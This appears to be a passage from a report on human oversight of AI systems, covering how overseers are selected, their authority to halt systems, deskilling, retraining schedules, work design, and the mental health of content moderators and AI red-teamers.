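Airport security offers the best-developed example of selecting people for a detection task. Hardmeier, Hofer and Schwaninger designed the X-ray Object Recognition Test to measure whether applicants have the visual abilities that screening requires before training. Applicants look at X-ray images of bags and decide whether each contains a gun or a knife. Most people already know these shapes, so the test depends little on knowledge of unusual threats. Weapons are harder to detect when they appear at an unfamiliar angle, other objects overlap them, or the bag is cluttered, and the test varies all three.

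The same researchers examined the test's predictive validity, meaning how well scores at hiring predict later performance. Screeners whom an airport had selected with the test detected prohibited items better than colleagues hired without it. This is encouraging, but the two groups may have differed in age or training, or applied in different job markets. The researchers measured detection with another image test, in which threats are much more common than at a real checkpoint.

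Employers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, r, between test scores and later performance. If the relationship is linear, the expected gain from selecting people by their scores is:

gain in performance = r × average test score of those hired

Both are in standard deviations above the average applicant. People in the top half of applicants score 0.8 standard deviations above average, and those in the top fifth score 1.4. Suppose the average applicant would reach a d′ of 2.5 on the job, the standard deviation between applicants is 0.5, and everyone has a false alarm rate of 5%. An employer that hired at random would get a hit rate of about 80%. The other figures, which are illustrative and not results from the airport test, are:

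| Correlation with job performance | Hit rate, hiring the top half | Hit rate, hiring the top fifth |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 84% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 89% |

A test with a correlation of 0.3 leaves most of the differences between people unexplained, but it would still cut missed errors from 20% to 14% if the employer could hire only the top fifth of applicants. To fill the 29 posts in the round-the-clock team described earlier, the employer would need 145 applicants. Few employers will attract that many trained radiologists, so selection tests are most promising for jobs with many applicants, such as the general operator role.

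An employer that wants to check its own hiring test has performance records only for the people it hired, all of whom scored well. Within such a narrow range of scores, the correlation between scores and performance will look weaker than it is among all applicants, so a low correlation among current staff is not a sufficient reason to scrap the test.

The airport test also measures a visual skill, such as spotting a knife under a laptop, that matters less for most AI oversight. Finding a false claim in a well-written report depends on knowledge and reasoning. Employers can still borrow the test's method by working out what makes errors hard to detect, building test items that vary in those respects, and comparing scores with later results. For written outputs, the items might vary in how plausible the error is, how far apart the contradictory passages are, and whether the reader needs an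 outside source to notice the error.

Confidence does not make someone a competent overseer. Gaube and colleagues cite a 2023 study by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, which found that overestimating their own competence can stop people from relying on AI appropriately. An interviewer who asks applicants how good they are at catching AI mistakes may therefore choose people who overestimate their ability.

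### Authority to stop the system

A skilled overseer still has to be willing to intervene. Gaube and colleagues list financial costs and reputational harm among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. An overseer with a stop button and formal permission to use it may still hesitate, knowing that the last person who pressed it had to explain an afternoon of lost production to an angry director.

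Stopping can mean rejecting a single output, halting one system, or suspending the use of all of them, and these differ greatly in how much they disrupt work. Overseers should be able to reject an output or halt a system without asking anybody. Suspending a whole service may need a manager's approval. In that case, a manager with the authority to decide has to be reachable even at 4 a.m., and the overseer should be able to impose a temporary halt until that manager answers. Article 26 requires the organisation to suspend a risky system, which it can hardly do if nobody on the night shift has the authority.

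How readily an overseer halts an AI system depends partly on what a halt costs. Suppose an unnecessary halt costs a company €5,000 and an unchecked failure costs it €1 million. Halting is worthwhile for the company whenever the probability of a real failure exceeds roughly 0.5%, which is the cost of the halt divided by the harm it would prevent. If the overseer loses €50 of bonus for a needless halt and €1,000 for a failure they let through, their own threshold is 5%, ten times the company's, so their pay discourages some halts that the company would want.

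The company can narrow this gap by charging halts to a central budget, keeping good-faith false alarms out of appraisals and thanking people who raise them. It should not simply increase the penalty for a miss. In theory, that would lower the threshold for halting, but it would also give people a reason to hide misses, and the company would lose the information it needs to improve the system.

Throughput targets have a similar effect in queue review. Gaube and colleagues warn that such targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. A reviewer with four and a half hours of review time and a target of 100 outputs a day has 2.7 minutes for each. If writing up a flagged output takes ten extra minutes, six flags use up an hour and leave 2.1 minutes for each check. Every flag makes the target harder to reach, so the reviewer has a reason to let doubtful cases pass even if nobody has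 told them to. Giving credit for the time spent on flags removes this penalty. Dropping the target and hiring enough reviewers for the volume would also remove the pressure.

An overseer's independence depends mostly on who they report to. If the manager who sets the production target also writes the overseer's appraisal, the overseer will be under pressure not to halt the system, because both know that a halt hurts the production figures. A separate reporting line, for instance to a safety or quality department, weakens that pressure. Somebody other than the production manager should also decide when to restart a halted system, or the manager may immediately reverse the overseer's decision. Sharing an office with the people who run the process does less harm to independence than sharing their bonus scheme, and an overseer who never talks to them will learn less about how the process fails.

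An overseer's authority should match their responsibility. Saghafian and colleagues observe that human operators end up answering for the consequences even as automation reduces their involvement and understanding. Gaube and colleagues warn that individual overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or the organisation. Before accepting the job, an applicant could reasonably ask for a written statement of what they may stop, how much time they will have for each case and what the organisation will take responsibility for.

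### When outputs exceed the overseer's knowledge

Hiring better people works only while somebody can tell good output from bad. An expert may be unable to judge an AI system's work because there is too much of it, it spans several fields, or it goes beyond what anyone in the field knows how to do. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An overseer who used to follow a model's steps may then have only its answer to check.

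At that point sensitivity approaches zero, and the overseer's flags are little better than a random sample. Rest, training in procedures and a second overseer with the same knowledge will not change this. A manager may not notice, because the overseer reads, approves and occasionally rejects outputs as before.

Overseers can check some work that they could not have produced themselves. Someone who could never have found the best delivery route can confirm that a proposed one visits every address and takes less time than the old one. Software can run tests on a program or verify a formal proof line by line. The overseer then has to decide what to test and whether the tests cover what matters, which takes different expertise from judging the output directly. A ten-year economic forecast can't be checked in these ways, because nobody can compare it with the result in time to act.

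When an AI system's output spans several fields, it can help to split the review between experts. A chemist, an engineer and a lawyer could each review their part of an AI-designed factory process, though all three may miss an error in how the parts fit together. Another AI system can review the work and direct people to doubtful passages. However, it may make the same mistakes as the first system if it was trained on similar data, and the person may be no better able to judge its criticism than the original answer.

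Overseers also need to recognise the limits of their competence. A hiring test can include outputs that nobody could judge from the material supplied, and give credit for the answer "I can't tell". The review software then has to offer that option next to "approve" and "reject", and the organisation needs somewhere to send those cases.

If a deployer has nowhere to send outputs that its overseers cannot judge, it should limit what the system may do. Gaube and colleagues think that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact, and that these systems might need restrictions built in before deployment. A company could let such a system propose changes but not carry them out, or let it act only where someone can reverse the result. Article 14 of the EU AI Act also supports such limits, because it requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system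 while it is in use. A deployer that cannot find anyone able to judge the outputs has reason to doubt that the system is fit for that use, and further recruitment will not resolve the problem.

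## How do overseers keep skills they seldom use?

An overseer who was well qualified when hired may become less so on the job, because the AI system now does the work that taught them to judge its output. Losing a skill because a machine now does the work is called deskilling. The concern predates modern AI, and its best-known statement is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper on industrial plants and aircraft.

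### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that depend on practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to keep correcting. Diagnosing a fault requires knowledge that people build up by trying things and seeing the results, and that they can recall quickly only if they use it often. An experienced operator who spends years watching a machine gets little of this practice and may end up performing like an inexperienced one.

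Operators usually have to take over from an automated system when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than in ordinary work. They also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the plant, but someone who has to take over in an emergency cannot do this. Calling a more experienced supervisor doesn't solve the problem if the supervisor has had no practice either. The most reliable automated systems give operators the least practice and so may need the greatest investment in training.

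The argument applies most directly to live monitoring where the overseer may have to take over. It also applies to queue review if judging an output takes the same knowledge as producing it.

Studies of airline pilots suggest that some skills last longer without practice than others. Werfelman (2015) describes a NASA-led experiment in which 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different levels of automation. The pilots still scanned instruments and handled the controls well, even if they rarely practised. They were worse at mental tasks such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. An FAA working group cites the experiment as evidence that skills such as navigation and recognising failures erode quickly without practice. Most AI oversight relies on mental skills like these.

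### Colonoscopy before and after AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, they used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors in the study had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

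| Period | AI | Procedures | Found at least one adenoma or cancer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Three months before | Not available | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

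The study does not establish that the AI caused the fall in detection. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The new patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas found per procedure hardly changed.

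Even with the AI on, detection was lower than before the AI was introduced, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. Either the AI could not make up for a decline in the doctors' performance, or something else had changed.

Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. The doctors still did 47% of their procedures without AI, and that much unaided practice supports this doubt. If the AI did lower their detection, they may have got used to waiting for its markers.

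In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. They found no lasting decline in how often the doctors detected a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
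| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first, though the uncertainty for the experienced doctors allows for a fall to about 23%. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any harm may fade after doctors stop using AI. That would not help an overseer who works with an AI system every day and must suddenly manage without it.

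Colonoscopy is a mild test of Bainbridge's argument, because the doctors still handled the camera and inspected the bowel themselves. An overseer who only approves finished outputs gets less practice than they did.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

The Polish doctors had learned to find adenomas long before they used AI. A junior who starts work with an AI system may never learn the equivalent skill, and a refresher course cannot restore a skill they never had. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the people monitoring automated plants were former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills.

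Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar code library. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and were not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. The programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves.

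Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts or code averaged at least 65%. These subgroups had only two to seven people each. People also chose their own approach, so those who learn better anyway may have been more likely to ask for explanations.

Other experiments had similar results. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a trial with about 1,000 high-school students found that an unrestricted AI tutor raised their scores on maths practice by 48% but lowered their later unaided exam scores by 17%. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. But recalling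 a line of code is a weak measure of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) also warns that experiments on brief AI assistance do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss.

AI can also help people learn if they still do the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* reviews another trial, in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better at colonoscopy, but it covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records.

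### Where future overseers will come from

Many organisations give juniors the routine work, and some of them become experts. If an AI system takes over that work, the organisation saves money on juniors now but may have nobody to oversee the system later. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls this the skill pipeline problem. It cites payroll data from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% from late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. These figures alone do not show that AI caused the fall.

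When an organisation hires too few juniors, the shortage of experts takes years to appear. Suppose it needs 100 expert overseers and loses 8% of them a year. If training takes seven years and 30% of juniors leave before finishing, it must hire 8 / 0.7, or about 11 juniors a year. If it starts hiring only four, nothing seems wrong for seven years, because earlier recruits are still qualifying. After that, fewer than three people qualify each year while about eight leave. Even if the organisation restores hiring as soon as it notices, the extra recruits will take seven years to qualify, and by then it will have lost more than a quarter of its experts.

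An organisation that has cut its junior posts could hire experts from elsewhere, but not if other employers have made the same cuts. A safer plan is to keep enough junior staff to replace the experts who leave, and to treat some of their work as training even when the AI could do it faster. A junior radiologist could read a set of scans unaided, then compare their findings with the AI's and discuss the differences with a senior colleague.

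### How quickly skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 457 reports on skills that involve movement. People who didn't use these skills lost half their gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and half their gains in speed after about 13. An older meta-analysis, *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), found that people lose cognitive skills more readily than physical ones. Someone who checks legal advice or diagnoses software faults may therefore lose skill faster than the 2025 paper estimates.

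Medical skills fade at very different rates. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that emergency airway and defibrillation skills decline four to six months after training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters lasts more than a year. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, novices kept 76% of their gain in speed and 68% of their reduction in errors after a year. In *Long-term retention assessment after simulation-based-training of pediatric procedural skills*, emergency doctors performed rare procedures on children 15% worse six months after training. Their performance then held roughly steady, but the benefit of the training had disappeared at four years.

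The table gives a rough estimate of what this means for retraining. It assumes that people lose accuracy steadily at the pooled rate, never use the skill between sessions and regain full accuracy at each session. The cost covers a four-hour session for each of the 29 people in the round-the-clock team described earlier.

| Time between sessions | Gain in accuracy lost before the next session | Staff hours a year |
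|---|---:|---:|
| 1 month | 8% | 1,392 |
| 3 months | 23% | 464 |
| 6 months | 46% | 232 |
| 12 months | 92% | 116 |

Retraining every three months is a reasonable starting point for rare but important interventions, because it requires less than a quarter of one full-time post. Annual training would leave overseers close to untrained by the end of the year. But most research on skill decay tests novices, and *Procedural Skills Decay in Emergency Medicine* found few data on fully qualified doctors. People with years of experience may need less frequent sessions. An organisation can check this by testing overseers just before each session, and can shorten the interval if they do badly.

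### Comparing the remedies

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. The options differ in cost and in how much is known about them.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator sessions | Good evidence that they teach skills, which then fade | Building the simulator, and time away from the job |
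| Scheduled work without the AI | Experts recommend it, but its effect on retention is uncertain | Slower work, and errors the AI might have prevented |
| Rotation between doing and overseeing | Little direct evidence, though occasional use may slow decay | Keeping enough real work for people to do |
| Periodic recertification | Can reveal a lost skill but does not restore it | Testing time, and cover for people who fail |

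Simulators are the only safe way to practise dangerous events. Trainees can learn how a process behaves on a simple simulator, but Bainbridge argues that they need a realistic, and therefore expensive, one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training should also cover general ways of solving problems. For queue review, practising on past outputs with known errors may be enough, and costs little.

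Scheduled work without the AI provides practice on real cases. The FAA's guidance to airlines, *Flightpath Management* (2022), encourages pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend similar practice for doctors, with separate audits of their work with and without AI. But the doctors in Poland worked without the software almost half the time, so if AI did cause the decline there, unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. Practice might be more useful with feedback, which a reviewer could get by judging a case alone and then seeing the AI's answer. This would also reduce the risk to the person whose case it is.

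Rotation suits organisations where people still do some of the work themselves. A claims handler might spend one day a week deciding claims and the other four reviewing the AI's decisions. Deciding claims also keeps the handler familiar with current cases, which a simulator may not do. Rotation is harder to arrange for a fleet of robots that nobody drives.

Recertification needs a test without AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a puzzle experiment in which people did better with AI than they did afterwards without it. People can also lose a skill after they are certified in it. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a first-aid and life-support test two years after certification.

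Short simulated incidents every three months and an annual test without AI would be an affordable start for most overseers. Queue reviewers could also review a few cases each week without AI. Nobody has tested this combination on people who oversee AI.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

Not every lost skill matters, because if an AI system does a task better than people, time spent preserving the human skill might do more good elsewhere. Van de Sande and colleagues describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less effort scanning each image for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel lining and choosing treatment. The researchers consider this safe only if people keep the abilities they need when the AI is missing, impaired or misleading.

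In the Science Media Centre's collection of comments, Tucker says one could argue that deskilling doesn't matter if doctors with AI find more cancers, but that a biased system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody checks it. The Polish data only weakly support the first argument. Doctors using the AI found more adenomas than they did without it during the same months, but fewer than they had found before it was introduced.

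Whether an overseer can do without a skill depends on what they have to do when the AI fails:

| Duty | Does the overseer need to be able to do the AI's task? |
|---|---|
| Halt a system that can stop safely | No, but they must recognise when to stop it and practise doing so |
| Take over a system that cannot simply stop | Yes, unless a reliable automatic backup can do it |
| Judge whether an output is right | Usually, unless an independent test can settle it |
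| Keep a service running when the AI is unavailable | Yes, unless the service can wait |

A warehouse operator who only has to stop a robot doesn't need to know how to drive it through the aisles. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, so someone or something must keep flying it. If a failure leaves only seconds to respond, even a well-practised person may be too slow. Bainbridge concludes that a process with such failures needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

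## What does oversight work do to the people who perform it?

Training keeps overseers capable, but the work can still bore them, exhaust them or, when the material is disturbing, make them ill. These effects matter for the overseers' own sake, and they can also weaken oversight. For example, someone who thinks their corrections change nothing has little reason to look carefully for errors.

### The SMART model of work design

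Work design is the content and organisation of a person's tasks, relationships and responsibilities. *The SMART model of work design* (Parker and Knight, 2024) sorts its most important features into five groups. In this model, good work is stimulating, gives people mastery and autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Design Work to Prevent Burnout*, the model merges one from 1976 that left out demands such as workload with one from 2001 that included them but grew to cover more than 30 job resources.

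| Characteristic | What good work provides | An oversight job that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety and problems to solve | Reading hundreds of similar conversations |
| Mastery | A clear role and feedback | Flagging errors and never hearing what happened next |
| Autonomous | Control over decisions, timing and methods | Taking cases in a fixed order at a fixed speed |
| Relational | Support from colleagues and contact with those who benefit | Working alone on anonymous cases |
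| Tolerable | A manageable load without conflicting duties | Answering for every output with time to read only a few |

Faas and colleagues argue that badly designed work can itself make oversight fail. Monotony weakens self-control and work that seems pointless weakens fitting intentions, which are two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The argument is plausible, but much of its support comes from research on other jobs. The two studies of AI oversight that Faas led recorded how people felt and worked, not how many errors they caught.

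### Checking an AI grader

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which 12 experienced graders, half of them psychologists and half computer scientists, checked marks that a language model had given to exam answers. In this queue review, each person had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's. They soon found this inefficient and described feeling frustrated, stressed, useless or bored. On reflection, they preferred to check only some answers, such as unusual ones, those with zero or full marks, or those of students just below the pass mark.

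Which answers people chose to check affected how they felt about the work. One participant checked answers with full marks, so they could only take marks away, and felt bad about it. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed unfairly and had a better experience than the rest of the group. But a reviewer who checks only narrow fails will never find an undeserved pass, so choosing the answers that are most satisfying to check may leave whole types of error unexamined.

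The participants then designed better interfaces on paper. Some left out the "accept" button because it tempted them to regrade each answer. Leaving it out could suit a reviewer who samples finished work, but not one who must approve every output before it takes effect. The researchers used these designs and the SMART model to derive 12 points for designers to consider, including varied cases, a clear role and visible results. Nobody built or tested the interfaces, so the workshops don't show whether these ideas work.

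### Three months of reviewing an AI assistant

The eight tutors in Faas and colleagues' field study also taught weekly classes and graded exercises. They found the oversight workload manageable and had enough freedom in how they did it. They complained mainly that the work was repetitive and isolating, and that its impact was invisible.

Tutors called the reading "boring" and "like a chore", and one said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". By the second workshop, after 12 weeks, all eight described the reading as repetitive. They did not know whether their comments had any effect. The feedback changed the assistant only once, because the lecturer first wanted to establish how good the comments were. The logs were anonymous, so tutors had no contact with the students they were trying to help.

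In week nine, the researchers made six changes:

| Change | How it fared |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Seven tutors valued the control, and the work became less monotonous |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Created a sense of community |
| An inbox with comments on the tutors' feedback | Valued, but tutors wanted comments more often |
| One revision of the assistant, based on their feedback | Made the purpose clearer, but doubts about impact remained |
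| A way to save conversations for later | Little discussed, though one tutor used it to bring cases to colleagues |
| Messages to students | Allowed more direct corrections but created little connection, as students could not reply |

Seven of the eight tutors reported more mastery after the changes, and the other reported no difference. The results for isolation were less clear. Tutors praised the sharing page, but all but one gave the task the same rating for sociability as before, or a lower one. Faas and colleagues suspect that the page made tutors notice how little contact the work had offered.

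The interface could not resolve disagreement about what the assistant should do. One tutor realised they had criticised a behaviour in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody in charge has to set the standard. Until there is one, an organisation cannot calculate a hit rate, because reviewers have not agreed on what counts as an error.

Eight people can reveal a problem, but they are too few to show how common it is. All eight complained, yet even if they had been a random sample of similar tutors and had answered independently, the true rate could be as low as 63% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). They were not a random sample, and they discussed the work in groups. The six changes also took effect together, with only about three weeks of term left and no comparison group, so the study cannot isolate the effect of any one change.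 The findings apply best to delayed review that people do alongside another job.

### Mental fatigue from supervising AI

A much larger survey covers people who use AI at work, most of whom are probably not assigned overseers. In *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) report on 1,488 US workers at large companies, whom they surveyed for Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI. They define "AI brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond what one's mind can cope with. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it at some point. These users described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, headaches and slower decisions.

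People who had more to check were more fatigued. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports that workers whose AI use required a lot of oversight, such as reading and interpreting generated text, put in 14% more mental effort and reported 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. UNLEASH's *Your employees have AI brain fry & it’s affecting your business* adds that people with brain fry had 33% more decision fatigue and made 11% more minor errors and 39% more major ones.

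These associations do not show that overseeing AI caused the fatigue or the errors. People with demanding jobs may have more AI output to check and be more tired for other reasons. The workers reported their own errors, and an exhausted person may miss some mistakes or remember others more vividly. The definition of brain fry names AI as the cause, so anyone who answered "yes" was also attributing the fatigue to AI. Because the question asked whether people had ever felt this way, the 14% could include people who felt it once as well as people who feel it every week.

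The figures on quitting need the same caution. About 34% of AI users with brain fry intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of those without it. Among 1,000 AI users, 140 would have brain fry, and about 48 of them would intend to leave. At the lower rate, 35 would. Even if brain fry caused the whole difference, only 13 more people in 1,000 would intend to leave because of it.

Checking AI-generated work may be tiring partly because reviewers are accountable for it. In interviews for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), practitioners said this accountability made them verify and justify the work more carefully. One reported having to work harder with AI than before, reading results line by line. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026) distinguishes the burden of assuring quality from the mental effort of sifting and refining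 many suggestions. Reviewers could therefore tire more when a tool offers five versions of a document instead of one, even if all five are sound.

### Reviewers of disturbing material

Some overseers have to read about abuse, violence or suicide. Someone who checks a psychotherapy chatbot's conversations will encounter such material, and red-teamers, who test AI systems by trying to make them misbehave, produce it deliberately. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares red-teamers with content moderators, who review queues of posts, images and videos for online platforms, often at high speed.

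Automation can make the remaining work more upsetting. *Locating Risk* (2025) notes that as AI takes over routine labelling, people increasingly handle the sensitive cases. A filter meant to reduce approval fatigue could have the same effect. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are disturbing, and a filter sends reviewers 500 outputs that include 95 of them. A reviewer who reads 100 outputs a day would see an average of 19 disturbing ones, compared with one in a random sample of unfiltered outputs.

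In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also compared 19 moderators in the Seattle area with 26 data labellers and technology support workers. Questionnaires measured symptoms in both samples, and trained interviewers also assessed the American sample.

| Share above the clinical threshold | International moderators | US moderators | US comparison group |
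|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), questionnaire | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD, interview | – | 5.3% | 0% |
| Depression, questionnaire | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder, interview | – | 15.8% | 0% |
| Hazardous drinking, questionnaire | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

Questionnaires suggested PTSD in five of the 19 American moderators, but interviewers diagnosed it in only one, so the evidence does not establish that a quarter of moderators have PTSD. Interviewers did rate the moderators' symptoms as more severe than the comparison group's. Gauthier and colleagues based their estimate that moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder on three cases among moderators and none in the comparison group. Eleven moderators had a history of major depression, but nobody had assessed them before they took the job, so some may already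 have been ill.

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) give a better idea of how common distress is, because 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at the one company they surveyed responded. About 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress, and 34% scored at a level associated with clinical depression. These rates may not apply to companies with harsher material or worse conditions.

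### Limits on exposure

Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly groups scored about the same as moderators who saw it less often. This suggests that days without such content may help. But the moderators judged for themselves what was distressing, so those in poor mental health may have reported more frequent exposure even when they saw the same content as others.

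Gauthier and colleagues found no significant link between moderators' symptoms and the hours per day they were exposed to distressing content. Most of the moderators were exposed for about four hours or less, possibly because employers already limited it, and this makes an effect hard to detect. Among the 90 international moderators who reported a qualifying trauma, each extra hour per day was associated with 0.64 more points on the PTSD questionnaire (95% confidence interval −0.64 to 1.91). The result doesn't show that a full day of such work is safe, because at the top of that interval four extra hours could add 7.6 points, on a scale where 27.5 indicates probable PTSD.

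Gauthier and colleagues recommend limiting daily and weekly exposure, but no study here establishes a safe number of hours. A cap also spreads the exposure across more people. If a team has 20 hours of disturbing material to review each week, one person could review it for four hours a day, five days a week, or five people could each do one four-hour session. The five-person rota avoids daily exposure but exposes four more people to material they may find hard to forget. It seems the better choice if all five volunteer and can withdraw without losing pay.

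### Pay, outsourcing and turnover

About 79% of the international moderators in Gauthier's survey earned $30,000 a year or less, while 58% of the American moderators earned at least $90,000. The two groups had almost the same rate of probable PTSD on the questionnaire. But the American rate comes from only 19 people, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 51%, so the similar rates don't show that pay makes no difference. Moderators in both samples who thought their employer cared less about wellness had more symptoms of depression, though depressed people may also see their workplace more negatively.

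Companies often buy this work from contractors. In *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), participants criticised strict quotas, low wages and weaker benefits than full-time employees receive. They also said outsourcing cuts moderators off from the teams they need to work with. In AI oversight, that separation would make the tutors' problem worse, because a reviewer at an outside firm may be unable to find out whether the developer fixed the error they reported.

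Direct employment by a large technology company does not guarantee good conditions. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) describes low pay and a lack of compensation for exposure to graphic content, based on responses from 134 data workers in Kenya, some of whom worked directly for such companies. Crowdworkers, who pick up small tasks online, often get little or no warning that a task may contain disturbing material, according to *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025).

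Turnover can hide the harm a job does, because the people it harms may leave. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that also employed the researchers. The moderators had paid time during their shifts for a resilience programme. Their secondary traumatic stress, which comes from exposure to other people's trauma, did not change significantly, but their burnout rose slightly.

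Only 131 of the 311 participants answered the third survey, 11 to 16 months into the job. The rest had left, started too late or chosen not to answer, so these figures do not give a turnover rate. Calculated from the published averages, the mean burnout score at the second survey was about 19.4 for people who did not answer the third, compared with 17.7 for those who did. The third survey may therefore have missed some of the people who were struggling most. The study also had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the programme protected anyone.

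### Tested and untested remedies

Of the ways to reduce distress, changing how material looks has the best experimental support. *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments in which blurred or greyscale images improved moderators' emotional responses without reducing their performance. Distress fell further when people could reveal parts of a blurred image as needed.

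Softening text has had less success. Park and colleagues had 80 people moderate 100 online comments. Some groups saw versions that hid the target of the hate speech or paraphrased the insults. Accuracy stayed between 75% and 80% in every group, but the changes did not reduce fatigue or improve mood. In interviews, participants still described the full system as a helpful buffer. One session may be too short to show a benefit that builds up over months, but the study gives employers no reason to replace exposure limits with softened text.

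Pleasant pictures during breaks are not a reliable remedy either. They reduced negative emotions in one experiment with people labelling videos of car accidents. But *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook and Cai, 2022) tested pictures of baby animals and landscapes with more than 300 experienced moderators and found that the accumulated strain of the job probably cancelled most of the benefit. The moderators who had done the job longest had the worst experience.

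Counselling may help some people, but offering it may not be enough. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma but no less general distress. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. An outside counsellor who reports nothing about individuals to the employer would address that worry, though the survey does not show that this improves health.

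For the organisation of the job itself, the evidence is thinner:

| Design choice | Tried with overseers | Plausible but untested |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing oversight with other work | The eight tutors had mixed jobs, but nobody compared them with full-time overseers | Planned rotation between tasks |
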